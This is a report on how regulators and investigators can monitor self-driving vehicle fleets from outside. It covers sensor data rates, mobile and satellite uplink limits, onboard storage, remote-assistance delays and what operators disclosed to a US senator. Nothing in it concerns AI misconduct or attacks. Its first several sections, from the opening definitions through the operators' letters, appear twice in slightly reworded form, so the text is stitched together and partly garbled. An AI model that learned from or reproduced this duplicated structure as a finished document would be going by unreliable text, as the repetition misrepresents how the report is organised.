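# What an outside overseer can observe about self-driving vehicles on the road when bandwidth and response time are limited

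## What an overseer wants to know and where the data are

A self-driving vehicle is a car, shuttle or truck that can drive without a human driver under stated conditions, such as on certain roads, up to a certain speed and in fair weather. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that one American robotaxi fleet had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, which together drove more than four million miles a week. In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for such systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

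The manufacturer of an ordinary car shows that the design is safe mainly before the model goes on sale. Chapman (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a study for the British transport ministry, argues that this is not enough for an automated driving system (ADS). A software or map update can change how the vehicle drives, and approval tests are unlikely to find every risk in an immature system, so someone has to keep checking the vehicles while they are in use. The operator, the company that runs the fleet, receives the vehicles' data first and can do some of this checking itself. Regulators, crash investigators and independent monitors, here called external overseers, must reach their own judgement from outside the company.

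Overseers cannot simply watch the vehicles, because the sensors produce far more data than a mobile network can carry and a vehicle must react faster than a distant person can. Operators also withhold some information that would be easy to send.

### One moment of driving

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 10 metres per second (about 22 miles an hour) past a parked van, and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. *TURBO* (Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain of computation that has to respond.

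The data start with the vehicle's sensors. Cameras take pictures from several angles, lidar measures distances with laser beams, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and microphones pick up sirens. The raw sensor data are by far the largest record on the vehicle and the only one that does not depend on how the automated driving system (ADS) interprets the scene.

Perception software turns the raw data into a map of nearby obstacles, drivable surfaces, signs and traffic lights. It produces an object list, which records types, positions and speeds but no images. For example, the list might contain a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, walking left at a little over a metre per second. A separate process, localization, estimates the vehicle's own position. Prediction software then forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds, and planning software uses the forecasts to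 choose a path and speed. The vehicle can record both the forecast tracks and the planned path. Control software converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking commands. The vehicle can log these commands alongside its actual speed and position, as well as fault codes, which are short messages about problems such as a blocked camera or an overheating computer.

The whole chain has a deadline. Designers aim for it to respond faster than humans, whose reaction times Schafhalter and colleagues put at 0.39 to 1.2 seconds.

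Comparing the records shows where a failure began. If the taxi hits the pedestrian and the object list has no pedestrian in it, perception failed. If the pedestrian is on the list but the forecast has them standing still, the trouble lies in prediction. If the forecast was right and the planned path ran through it anyway, the planner is at fault, and if the plan was to stop but the car did not slow down, an investigator looks at the commands and the brakes. (Some newer systems merge several stages into one neural network. They have an object list only if the designers add one as an extra output.)

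The later records are much smaller than the raw data, so they suit a narrow connection, but they also contain every mistake made in earlier processing. Schafhalter and colleagues show a street scene from a public Waymo dataset that they ran through two detection models. The smaller model detected the two nearby vehicles but missed a pedestrian at the side of the road. The larger one detected the pedestrian, though it drew a wrong outline around a distant vehicle. An overseer who had only the smaller model's object list would have no reason to doubt that the street had two vehicles and nobody on foot.

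### From the vehicle to the overseer

Data leave a vehicle by two routes. Small or urgent items are sent during the trip over the uplink, the radio path from the vehicle to the mobile network. Bulk recordings stay on the vehicle until it returns to its depot, where staff can copy them over a cable or a fast local network. Onboard storage is limited, so the vehicle overwrites much of what it records before either route is available. Both routes end on the operator's servers, so an outside overseer normally sees only what the operator passes on.

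Letters that seven operators sent in February and March 2026 to Edward J. Markey, a US senator who had asked about their remote staff, show how much selection this involves. The first, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), comes from a company that runs driverless trucks, and the others come from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to Waymo's reply, a special team documents the scene after a collision with photographs, police reports and sensor logs, both for the company's own use and for reports to the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA) and to motor vehicle departments. An official who reads such a report therefore starts from a file that the operator's staff put together. Some data are lost at an earlier stage. According to May Mobility's reply, the company does not keep the raw data streamed to its remote staff once a session ends.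 It does record their screens and log their proposals, so part of what they saw survives, but the operator holds those records.

Some gaps in the data have nothing to do with bandwidth. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report Senator Edward J. Markey's office published after the letters, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in to help. A count of help requests takes only a few bytes, and Waymo's reply confirms that the company keeps detailed figures by city and time of day, which it withholds as confidential business information. Waymo considers the raw number uninformative because the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person answers. May Mobility objects that figures from different companies are not comparable without a standard definition. That objection seems right to me, but it is a reason to agree on a definition rather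 than to withhold the figures.

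## What an overseer wants to know and where the data are

A self-driving vehicle is a car, shuttle or truck that can drive without a human driver under stated conditions, for example on certain roads, up to a certain speed and in fair weather. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that one American robotaxi fleet had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and drove more than four million miles a week. In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for such systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

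The manufacturer of an ordinary car shows that the design is safe largely once, before the model goes on sale. Chapman (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a study for the British transport ministry, argues that this is not enough for an ADS, because a software or map update can change how the vehicle drives and approval tests are unlikely to find every risk in an immature system. Checks must therefore continue while the vehicles are in use. The company that runs the fleet, the operator, receives the vehicles' data first and can do some of this checking itself. Regulators, crash investigators and independent monitors are external overseers, who must reach their own judgement from outside the company.

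An outside overseer cannot simply watch the vehicles, because their sensors produce far more data than a mobile network can carry and a vehicle must react faster than a distant person can. Operators also withhold some information that would be easy to send.

### One moment of driving

Suppose a driverless taxi is passing a parked van at 10 metres per second (about 22 miles an hour) when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. *TURBO* (Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain of computation that has to respond.

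The first data come from the sensors. Cameras take pictures from several angles, lidar measures distances with laser beams, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and microphones pick up sirens. These raw sensor data are by far the largest record on the vehicle and the only one that does not depend on the ADS's interpretation of the scene.

Perception software turns the raw data into a map of nearby obstacles, drivable surfaces, signs and traffic lights. The record from this stage is the object list, which gives types, positions and speeds but contains no images. For example, it might list a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, walking left at a little over a metre per second. A separate process, localization, estimates where the vehicle is. Prediction software then forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds, and planning software uses those forecasts to choose a path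 and a speed. The vehicle can record both the forecast tracks and the planned path. Finally, control software converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking commands. The vehicle can log these commands alongside its actual speed and position, as well as fault codes, which are short messages about problems such as a blocked camera or an overheating computer.

The whole chain must finish by a deadline. Designers aim to beat human reaction times, which Schafhalter and colleagues put at 0.39 to 1.2 seconds.

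Comparing the records shows where a failure began. If the taxi hits the pedestrian and the object list has no pedestrian in it, perception failed. If the pedestrian is on the list but the forecast has them standing still, the trouble lies in prediction. If the forecast was right and the planned path ran through it anyway, the planner is at fault, and if the plan was to stop but the car did not slow down, an investigator looks at the commands and the brakes. (Some newer systems merge several stages into one neural network. They have an object list only if the designers add one as an extra output.)

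The later records are much smaller than the raw data, so they are easier to send over a narrow connection, but they also contain every mistake made in earlier steps. Schafhalter and colleagues show the results of running two detection models on a street scene from a public Waymo dataset. The smaller model detected the two nearby vehicles but missed a pedestrian at the side of the road. The larger one detected the pedestrian but drew a wrong outline around a distant vehicle. An overseer who had only the smaller model's object list would see two vehicles and no pedestrian, and would have no reason to suspect an error.

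### From the vehicle to the overseer

Data leave a vehicle by two routes. Small or urgent items go out during the trip over the uplink, the radio path from the vehicle to the mobile network. Bulk recordings stay on board until the vehicle returns to its depot, where staff can copy them over a cable or a fast local network. Storage is limited, so the vehicle may overwrite a recording before anyone has copied it. Both routes end on the operator's servers, so the external overseer normally sees only what the operator passes on.

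Seven operators described parts of this path in February and March 2026, in letters to Edward J. Markey, a US senator who had asked about their remote staff. The published set begins with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a company that runs driverless trucks, followed by replies from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Waymo wrote that after a collision, a special team documents the scene with photographs, police reports and sensor logs, for its own use and for reports to bodies such as NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. An official who reads such a report therefore starts from a file that the operator's staff put together. Some data are lost earlier on the path. May Mobility wrote that it does not keep the raw data streamed to its remote staff once a session ends, but that it records their screens and logs their proposals, so the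 company still holds part of what they saw.

Bandwidth does not explain every gap in the data. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report Senator Edward J. Markey's office published after the letters, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in to help. A count of help requests takes up only a few bytes, and Waymo confirms in its reply that it keeps detailed figures by city and time of day, which it withholds as confidential business information. Waymo also considers the raw number uninformative because the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person answers. May Mobility objects that figures from different companies are not comparable without a standard definition. Both objections are fair warnings about how to read the numbers, but they are weaker reasons to withhold them from a regulator, which could set the definition and receive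 the figures in confidence.

In its reply, Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but it did not give the total number of interactions. Without the totals, a reader cannot tell how much of the drop came from fewer obstacle interactions and how much from more interactions of other kinds.

Passengers, other road users, street cameras and the press can give an overseer information that doesn't come through the operator. Chapman includes these sources among the possible measures of risk but warns that such feedback may be subjective, biased and hard to standardise.

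### Assisting, driving and monitoring

Operators employ remote staff who can look through a vehicle's cameras, but these people mostly do not oversee the vehicle. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state motor vehicle department's rules for autonomous vehicles, distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives the ADS information, advice or a revised goal so that a trip can continue, from a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Monitoring differs from both because it means observing how a vehicle drives, live or afterwards, in order to judge it. The California rules list assistance, driving, customer support and dispatching as examples of remote support, but not monitoring for safety.

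Most of the seven companies offer assistance only, and their ADS can reject the advice. Tesla says its staff can also take direct control as a last resort, but only when the vehicle is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they can drive it no faster than 10. Zoox says its remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. Waymo says its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. About 70 of them are on duty at a time for its 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

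Remote assistants therefore see only the moments when the software registered some ambiguity. The software doesn't request help when it makes a mistake with high confidence. For example, if the taxi's perception software misses the pedestrian beside the van, nothing in the object list is ambiguous, so the taxi doesn't contact an assistant.

### Four questions with different deadlines

An overseer's questions differ in how soon they need an answer, and each calls for different data.

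| Question | Deadline | Data that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone act now? | Seconds | Position, speed, fault codes, a crash alert, perhaps a live picture |
| Is a fault spreading through the fleet? | Hours to days | Small counts from every vehicle, with software version, place and time |
| What happened in this event? | Days to weeks | Every available record from one vehicle, for a short period |
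| How often does a kind of failure occur? | Months | Failures and hours driven, including driving in which nothing seemed to happen |

An invented reference fleet helps put numbers on these. It has 1,000 vehicles that each drive 12 hours a day, for a total of 12,000 vehicle-hours a day. Each vehicle produces 8 gigabits of raw data per second but can upload only 80 megabits per second, a hundredth of that. The figures are realistic in size, but real vehicles and networks vary a good deal.

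**Must someone act now?** The ADS has to avoid a pedestrian by itself, because latency, the delay before data reach the other end of a link, leaves a distant person too little time to react. People can help afterwards, for example when a passenger is injured or the car is stuck across a tram line. When an ADS cannot or should not continue a trip, it is supposed to bring the vehicle to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, but that stop may still be in a live traffic lane. A short status message is enough to raise the alarm, but it goes to the operator rather than an outside overseer. The overseer usually asks later whether the operator responded in time, and needs time stamps to find out.

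**Is a fault spreading?** Vehicles that run the same software share its flaws. If a flaw causes a failure once in 10,000 vehicle-hours, a single vehicle in the reference fleet would have that failure about once every two years and three months, while the fleet as a whole would have it more than once a day. Failure counts from all the vehicles are therefore more useful than video from one, which is of little use, provided that the counts include the software version. If a new release makes some failure ten times as frequent and 100 of the 1,000 vehicles run that release, the rate for the whole fleet does not quite double, and an analyst could mistake the increase for ordinary variation.

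**What happened?** Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US crash investigator, that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office asks whether a slow connection had given the assistant an outdated view, and why the vehicle followed the advice. To answer, an investigator needs the images shown to the assistant and when they appeared, the question the assistant received and the reply, the object list's entries for the bus and its sign, and the planned path, all timed by the same clock.

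The UN rules provide for a recorder that stores part of this data, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). It stores time-stamped events, such as the ADS switching on or leaving its permitted conditions, and continuous data on vehicle movement and sensors around a trigger such as a collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. An April 2026 correction to the draft rules, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), makes images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. A vehicle that passes a school bus without touching anything may never set off a collision trigger.

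To learn **how often** something happens, an overseer needs a count of events and the miles driven, and the most serious events are too rare to count quickly. Waymo's reply reports 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, across 127 million miles. If each vehicle in the reference fleet drove about 190 miles a day, as Waymo's do, the fleet would need about 22 months to cover that distance.

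Chapman recommends combining two kinds of measure for this reason. Lagging measures count harm that has already occurred, such as crashes that fire an airbag. They are precise, in that nearly everything they flag is a real event. Such events are rare, so the vehicle can store rich data about each. But the recall of these measures, the share of real events they catch, falls sharply for milder incidents. Leading measures count warning signs, which are much more common. One is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For the taxi and the pedestrian, it is two seconds if the pedestrian is in the taxi's path and neither changes course. A fleet can collect thousands of these values for every serious crash.

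These measures are proxies, however, and how well they predict crashes has to be checked for each type of vehicle. They are also usually calculated from the vehicle's list of detected objects. If the vehicle failed to detect a pedestrian, it has no distance to use in the calculation, so the near miss is not counted. To find such near misses, an overseer needs raw images from stretches of driving that were not selected for being eventful.

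## How much sensor data can leave the vehicle

Raw images are the best record for finding what the ADS missed, but they are also the hardest to get off the vehicle. A data budget compares the total data the sensors produce each second with what each link can carry, which shows how much of the raw imagery an overseer can expect to receive. Engineers measure links in bits per second and storage in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a link of 80 megabits per second (Mbps) moves 10 megabytes per second.

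### What each sensor produces

The data rate of a camera's uncompressed video is the number of pixels per frame, times 24 bits of colour per pixel, times the number of frames per second. A camera with 1,920 by 1,040 pixels that takes ten frames a second produces 479 Mbps, and one with 1,920 by 1,200 pixels that takes 33 frames a second produces 1.8 gigabits per second (Gbps). Schafhalter and colleagues give both figures, for cameras in two public driving datasets. Five of the faster cameras would produce more data than a whole vehicle in the reference fleet, which produces 8 Gbps.

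A lidar's data rate depends on how many points it measures per second and how many bytes each point takes up. *Statistical Analysis and End-to-End Performance Evaluation of Traffic Models for Automotive Data* (Bullo, Ashtari Gargari et al., 2025) uses sweeps from a 64-beam lidar, each with about 120,000 points and 3.2 megabytes of data. At ten sweeps a second, that comes to 256 Mbps. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter et al., 2025) reports a measured rate of 277 Mbps for a 64-beam lidar on a research vehicle in Minneapolis. Each radar on that vehicle produced less than 2 Mbps, and the positioning and motion sensors together produced just under 1 Mbps.

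Video compresses well because successive frames are nearly alike. In *Can the Cloud Drive?*, Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) allow 30 to 120 Mbps for six compressed high-definition cameras and 20 to 80 Mbps for a compressed lidar, and use 100 Mbps for the whole set in their calculations. Lidar compression has no accepted standard. Fezeu and colleagues merged all the points inside each small cube of space, which reduced their lidar data rate to 121 Mbps with 10-centimetre cubes and 51 Mbps with half-metre cubes.

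| Sensor | As produced | Compressed or thinned |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 479 Mbps to 1.8 Gbps | 5 to 20 Mbps |
| One 64-beam lidar | 256 to 277 Mbps | 20 to 121 Mbps |
| One radar | 1.4 to 1.7 Mbps | Small enough to send as it is |
| Positioning and motion sensors | Just under 1 Mbps | Small enough to send as they are |

Compression removes detail that an overseer may need. Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, compressed camera images and lidar sweeps to different degrees and ran a detection model on the results. Compressing the images reduced detection of pedestrians and motorcycles most, while thinning the lidar data reduced detection of traffic cones and pedestrians most. They used only 81 samples, but Fezeu and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with bicycles becoming nearly undetectable under strong video compression. Both results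 are for software, and a person watching the same video might do better. Still, if a cyclist is missing from a compressed clip, an investigator cannot conclude that the vehicle's sensors missed the cyclist.

### Why published totals differ

NVIDIA's *Shifting Paradigms, Not Gears* puts the output of 50 vehicles driving six hours a day at 1.6 petabytes, which works out at 5.3 terabytes (TB) an hour per vehicle. EdgeConneX's *Data Ingest for Autonomous Fleets*, a page from a data centre company, puts each vehicle's output at roughly 1 TB an hour. The reference fleet's 8 Gbps is 3.6 TB an hour, between the two.

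Some of the spread in these estimates comes from differences between vehicles. According to Zhang and colleagues, a Baidu Apollo vehicle has 13 cameras and 2 lidars, while a Waymo vehicle has 29 cameras and 4 lidars. Estimates also depend on video resolution. Data Center Frontier's *Rolling Zettabytes* gives 300 gigabytes (GB) an hour for 720p, a basic high-definition format, and 5.4 TB an hour for 4K, both at 30 frames a second. The pixel formula gives the same figure for 720p but only 2.7 TB for 4K, so the 5.4 TB figure must rest on a further assumption, perhaps twice as many bits per pixel.

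"Raw" also has no fixed meaning. Fezeu and colleagues list their front camera at 25 Mbps and call its feed raw, although each frame is a compressed JPEG image. They budget only 8 Mbps for a camera stream. Zhang and colleagues cite 45.6 Mbps for a 64-beam lidar, a sixth of the rate measured in Minneapolis, even though both groups work at the University of Minnesota and share several members. Differences in file format probably explain part of this gap, since some formats store many more numbers per point.

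Some data totals cover everything the sensors produce, while others cover only what leaves the vehicle. Data Center Frontier reports an industry estimate that vehicles will upload about 30% of their video to improve the software and about 2% as an audit trail for accidents and traffic incidents. An overseer who receives a total from an operator should therefore ask for the number of sensors, their resolution and frame rate, the compression, and the point between sensor and upload where the operator measured the total.

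### What a mobile network can carry

Fezeu and colleagues tested whether commercial 5G could carry enough sensor data for a person to drive a vehicle remotely. They first recorded sensor data from their research vehicle on a 1,748-kilometre drive. They then streamed the recordings through ordinary smartphones to a server in the same region while driving three loops in central Minneapolis, each 4 to 6 kilometres long. They completed about 70 laps over six months, at rush hour and at quieter times.

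They also ran bulk transfers while driving at 16 to 65 kilometres an hour to find the best speeds available. The uplink averaged 47 Mbps on AT&T, 72 Mbps on Verizon and 78 Mbps on T-Mobile, and the downlink averaged 263, 570 and 527 Mbps respectively. Four compressed cameras and one 64-beam lidar need 309 Mbps, about four times the best average uplink.

Streaming video from a single camera was feasible. With a modern video format, only about 0.5% of frames from the front camera took longer than the usual remote-driving target of 100 milliseconds to arrive. Lidar was too slow, with a median delay of about 6 seconds for full sweeps, and thinning the data on a grid of half-metre cubes reduced the median only to 2 seconds.

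The connection is uneven, which average speeds don't show. When the signal went from good to poor, the average delay of a frame from three merged cameras rose from 400 to 770 milliseconds. Transmission errors force the phone to send data again, and as the error rate rose from below 5% to above 10%, the delay for a single camera rose from 610 to 950 milliseconds. During a handover, when the phone switches base stations, the delay rose from 48 to 89 milliseconds. The tests ran under different loads, so only the change within each is meaningful. In one run, a drop in connection speed raised the delay from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds. Handovers back and forth between the same two stations tended to happen when the vehicle was turning.

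Zhang and colleagues found lower uplink speeds, below 40 Mbps in 90% of their measurements, below 20 Mbps in 80% and below 10 Mbps in almost 70%. Even if the fastest tenth had all reached 174 Mbps, the highest uplink speed in the Minneapolis study, the average would be only about 30 Mbps. The two sets of measurements must therefore come from quite different conditions. I would plan a monitoring scheme around the speed available nine times out of ten and treat the reference fleet's 80 Mbps as a speed to expect only in good conditions.

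### Many vehicles in one cell

Phones and vehicles in the same cell, the area covered by one base station antenna, share that antenna's capacity. When Fezeu and colleagues had two vehicles stream lidar data at the same time, each got roughly half of the radio resources, and a recording that took 15 minutes to send from one vehicle alone took nearly 30.

Crowds make this much worse. In *Comprehensive Analysis of Cellular Uplink Performance in a Dense Stadium Deployment*, Shuvo, Nabil and colleagues (2026) measured phone connections at an American football stadium with about 80,000 seats. On game days, Verizon's main 5G channel had a median downlink of 11.5 Mbps but a median uplink of only 0.5 Mbps. One of T-Mobile's lower-frequency channels still had an uplink of 10 Mbps. The high-frequency channels have a weak uplink partly because phones transmit at low power, and partly because phones and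 the base station take turns on the same frequency and most turns go to the downlink. Low power limited the uplink even when the stadium was empty.

Parsa and colleagues modelled how vehicles in New York City would share cellular capacity. In their model, a 5G cell has about 250 Mbps of uplink capacity, enough for two vehicles that each send a compressed sensor set at 100 Mbps. At the reference fleet's 80 Mbps per vehicle, the same cell could serve three vehicles, and a cell with 5G-Advanced, the next stage of the standard, could serve eight with its capacity of about 700 Mbps. A city-wide average can understate congestion, because robotaxis gather at stations, airports and stadiums, where many other people are also using their phones.

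Newer networks should let vehicles send more data. Parsa and colleagues assume 10 to 50 Mbps per user for 5G and 50 to 200 Mbps for 5G-Advanced, but the second range is a target for the standard that nobody has yet shown on a busy street. Some of the improvements are already in use. In *Performance Comparison of 5G NR Uplink MIMO and Uplink Carrier Aggregations*, Shao and Arunruangsirilert (2025) tested sending two streams of data at once on the same frequency over T-Mobile's network. On a walk through downtown Toledo, Ohio, the median uplink was 96 Mbps, and it was above 43 Mbps 90% of the time. Using two channels at once was faster still. But they scaled their results as if one phone had the whole cell to itself, so a vehicle in traffic would get less.

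### Satellite links

Satellite links can fill gaps in mobile coverage, and some robotaxis will have terminals built in. Tesla's Cybercab will have a Starlink terminal with download speeds of up to 375 Mbps, according to AutoTechInsight's *Tesla confirms Cybercab as first vehicle with built-in Starlink internet*. Monitoring depends on upload speed, which is much lower. Starlink expects 5 to 25 Mbps on its roaming plans. Upload speeds are rising, however. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog (2026) reports that median Starlink uploads reached at least 20 Mbps in 22 US states in the second half of 2025, compared with none a year earlier.

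A moving vehicle can also lose its line of sight to the satellites. Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen (2025), in *Towards Reliable Connectivity*, drove around Copenhagen with terminals for two satellite networks, Starlink and OneWeb, and with two 5G connections, and tried to send 5 Mbps over each. In the city centre, the uplinks failed to deliver data within half a second about 17% of the time on Starlink and 21% on OneWeb, but almost never on 5G. Many of the satellite dropouts came just after the vehicle turned at an intersection, when buildings blocked the new line of sight. Zhao, Baude and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching*, found that on about 500 kilometres of roads in the American Midwest, bridges, road signs and trees interrupted a moving terminal more often than trees interrupted a fixed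 one.

Both kinds of network thus have trouble when a vehicle turns. An overseer who relies on a live stream may lose it at intersections, which are among the places where it matters most. A second connection reduces the losses. In Copenhagen, using both satellite systems together cut outages in the city centre to about 2%.

### The budget for the reference fleet

Over a 12-hour day, a vehicle in the reference fleet can upload 432 GB, which is 1% of its raw data, or the raw data from about seven minutes of driving. The table shows how long various recordings take to transfer from one vehicle. The compressed version is the 100 Mbps set from Parsa and colleagues, and the depot link is a 10 Gbps cable.

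| Recording | Size | Over the 80 Mbps uplink | Over the depot link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, raw | 20 GB | 33 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 20 seconds, compressed | 250 megabytes | 25 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 12 hours, one camera at 8 Mbps | 43 GB | 1.2 hours | 35 seconds |
| 12 hours, all sensors, compressed | 540 GB | 15 hours | 7 minutes |
| 12 hours, all sensors, raw | 43 TB | 50 days | 9.6 hours |

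At 10 Mbps, the raw 20-second clip would take almost four and a half hours.

Even at the depot, copying a day's raw data takes 9.6 of the 12 hours for which the vehicle is parked, and the vehicle may also need cleaning or repairs in that time. Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026) reports an estimate from Ming Maa, whose company manages Waymo's vehicles in Phoenix, that a mid-sized market needs four to six depots. If the reference fleet had five, each would have to copy the data of 200 vehicles every night. To finish within 12 hours, each depot would need a total capacity of 1.6 terabits per second, and the fleet would add 43 petabytes to the operator's storage every day. Some companies move the discs instead. EdgeConneX describes technicians who take discs out of the vehicles and load them at a nearby data centre. This is faster than using a slow cable, but the operator still has to store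 the data.

Storage on the vehicle sets another limit. Suppose each vehicle has 10 TB for recordings in a ring buffer, which overwrites its oldest data unless a command protects them. Raw data fill it in 2 hours and 47 minutes, so by the end of the day more than three quarters of the raw data has been overwritten. The vehicle therefore has to select what to keep while it is still driving, because neither the operator nor a regulator can recover overwritten data later.

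Compressed recordings from all the sensors take up 540 GB a day, so the same 10 TB would hold 18 days of driving. An operator may have good reasons to delete these recordings sooner, such as passengers' privacy or wear on its discs, but the size of the raw data doesn't justify it. An overseer can reasonably ask how long the operator keeps compressed recordings and why.

### Sending at once, sending later or waiting for the depot

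When the vehicle should send data depends on which of the overseer's four questions the data are needed for. If someone may have to act now, the vehicle has to send its alert immediately. Even at the 0.5 Mbps of the crowded stadium channel, a 5-kilobyte message takes less than a tenth of a second to transmit. The vehicle may not be able to send a live picture, because one compressed camera feed at 8 Mbps would use 80% of a 10 Mbps connection, and most of the connections that Zhang and colleagues measured were slower.

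Counts that show whether a fault is spreading through the fleet can arrive a few hours late, so the vehicle can queue them and send them when the network has spare capacity. If the vehicle keeps each count until the server confirms receipt, a lost connection will delay the data but not destroy them.

To help an overseer find out what happened in a particular event, the vehicle first protects the raw recording from being overwritten, which needs no connection. It can then send a compressed clip, which takes 25 seconds on a good connection or a little over three minutes at 10 Mbps, and upload the raw version at the depot. After a serious crash, the vehicle may never reach the depot, in which case someone has to recover the storage by hand. Investigators will then want a chain of custody, meaning a record of who has held the data at each step. Commercial services already offer this for ordinary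 uploads, as Amazon Web Services' *How Rivian transformed its Autonomy data ingestion* describes for an American carmaker.

Recordings of ordinary driving help an overseer estimate how often a kind of failure occurs, and vehicles can upload them at the depot. Sending them over the mobile uplink instead would save time but could bias the estimate. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues found that on a forest road outside Copenhagen, 4% of uplink packets on one mobile network and 26% on the other took more than half a second or never arrived. In the suburbs, almost none were that late or lost. If a vehicle drops recordings it cannot send, the overseer will get too few from forest roads and crowded stadiums, and any failures that are more common there will look rarer than they are.

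## What a remote person can see and do in time

A remote person can use live data to intervene only if they understand the scene and respond before it changes. Slow networks cause part of the delay, but the person usually causes more, particularly when many vehicles send requests for help at once, as Waymo's cars did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

### From the camera to the vehicle's response

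Seven steps lie between an event on the road and a response directed from a distance:

1. Capture: a camera takes its next frame. At ten frames a second, up to 100 milliseconds can pass before an event appears in one.
2. Encoding: a computer on the vehicle compresses the frame.
3. Uplink: the frame travels to the operator's centre. Weak signals, handovers and crowded cells add delay here.
4. Display: a computer at the centre decodes the frame and shows it.
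5. Understanding: the person works out what is happening and chooses an answer.
6. Reply: the answer travels back over the downlink.
7. Execution: the ADS checks the answer against what its sensors now detect, then acts on it or rejects it.

At 30 miles an hour, a vehicle travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds and 67 metres in five seconds. Motional told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that data take 300 milliseconds to reach its remote staff and 80 milliseconds to return. If a staff member needs five seconds to understand the scene and answer, the total delay is 5.38 seconds, and the vehicle travels 72 metres in that time. The staff member's five seconds make up 93% of the delay. Halving both network delays would shorten the distance by about 2.5 metres, while answering one second sooner would shorten it by 13.

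The taxi in the first section, 20 metres from a pedestrian at 10 metres per second, shows why a remote person cannot prevent most collisions. Braking firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, the taxi stops in 10 metres, so it must start braking within one second. A latency of 150 milliseconds in each direction leaves the person 0.7 seconds to see the pedestrian and react, even if capture, encoding and display take no time. Only someone with quick reactions who was already watching that taxi could stop it in time.

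A decision can go to a remote person if the vehicle can wait safely for the answer and the answer will still be right when it arrives. A closed lane will probably still be closed in a minute, so a remote person can confirm the closure, suggest a way around it or send a recovery crew. Gaps in traffic and the movements of pedestrians change within a second, so the vehicle itself must brake, steer around people, give way and make the final check on any advice. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path.

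Low speed makes remote control more practical. At 2 miles an hour, a vehicle moves only 22 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car at that speed onto the shoulder of a fast road, but according to the company's letter, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### How old the picture is

Age of information is the time since the newest data the remote person has received were generated. It differs from latency, which is the time a single message takes to arrive. If a vehicle sends an update every T seconds and each takes L seconds to arrive, the age rises from L to L + T and then drops back to L when the next update arrives, so it averages L + T/2. With a latency of 150 milliseconds and one status message a second, the overseer's information is on average 650 milliseconds old.

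The difference between latency and age of information matters most when the connection fails. Latency statistics usually cover only the messages that arrived, so a complete dropout may not affect them, but the age of information grows for as long as the dropout lasts. Suppose an assistant's picture is four seconds old, as happened to streams in the Minneapolis tests, and the assistant takes five seconds to answer. When the reply reaches the vehicle 150 milliseconds later, the picture it was based on is more than nine seconds old. Even if the vehicle has stood still, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second would have covered about 46 metres.

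An investigator who suspects that a remote assistant gave outdated advice, as in the school bus case, therefore needs to know when the camera took the newest frame on the assistant's screen. The average latency of the operator's network isn't enough to determine this.

### What the companies reported

Markey asked the seven companies for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a person began to deal with it, and from the person's input until the vehicle acted. Those two intervals would have covered most of the steps between the request and the vehicle's action. The companies that gave numbers, in their letters or in follow-up messages during February and March 2026, mostly gave the one-way latency of the connection instead.

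| Company | One-way latency | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | 3.4 m |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 1.3 to 1.9 m; worst case 6.7 m |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | 4.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | 4.0 m and 1.1 m |
| Aurora | None given | – |
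| Tesla | None given | – |

The latency figures can't be used to rank the companies. Waymo's is a median, and nobody outside the company knows how much longer its slower messages take, while Zoox's is a worst case. Waymo also defines latency as transmission time, which may leave out capture, encoding and display.

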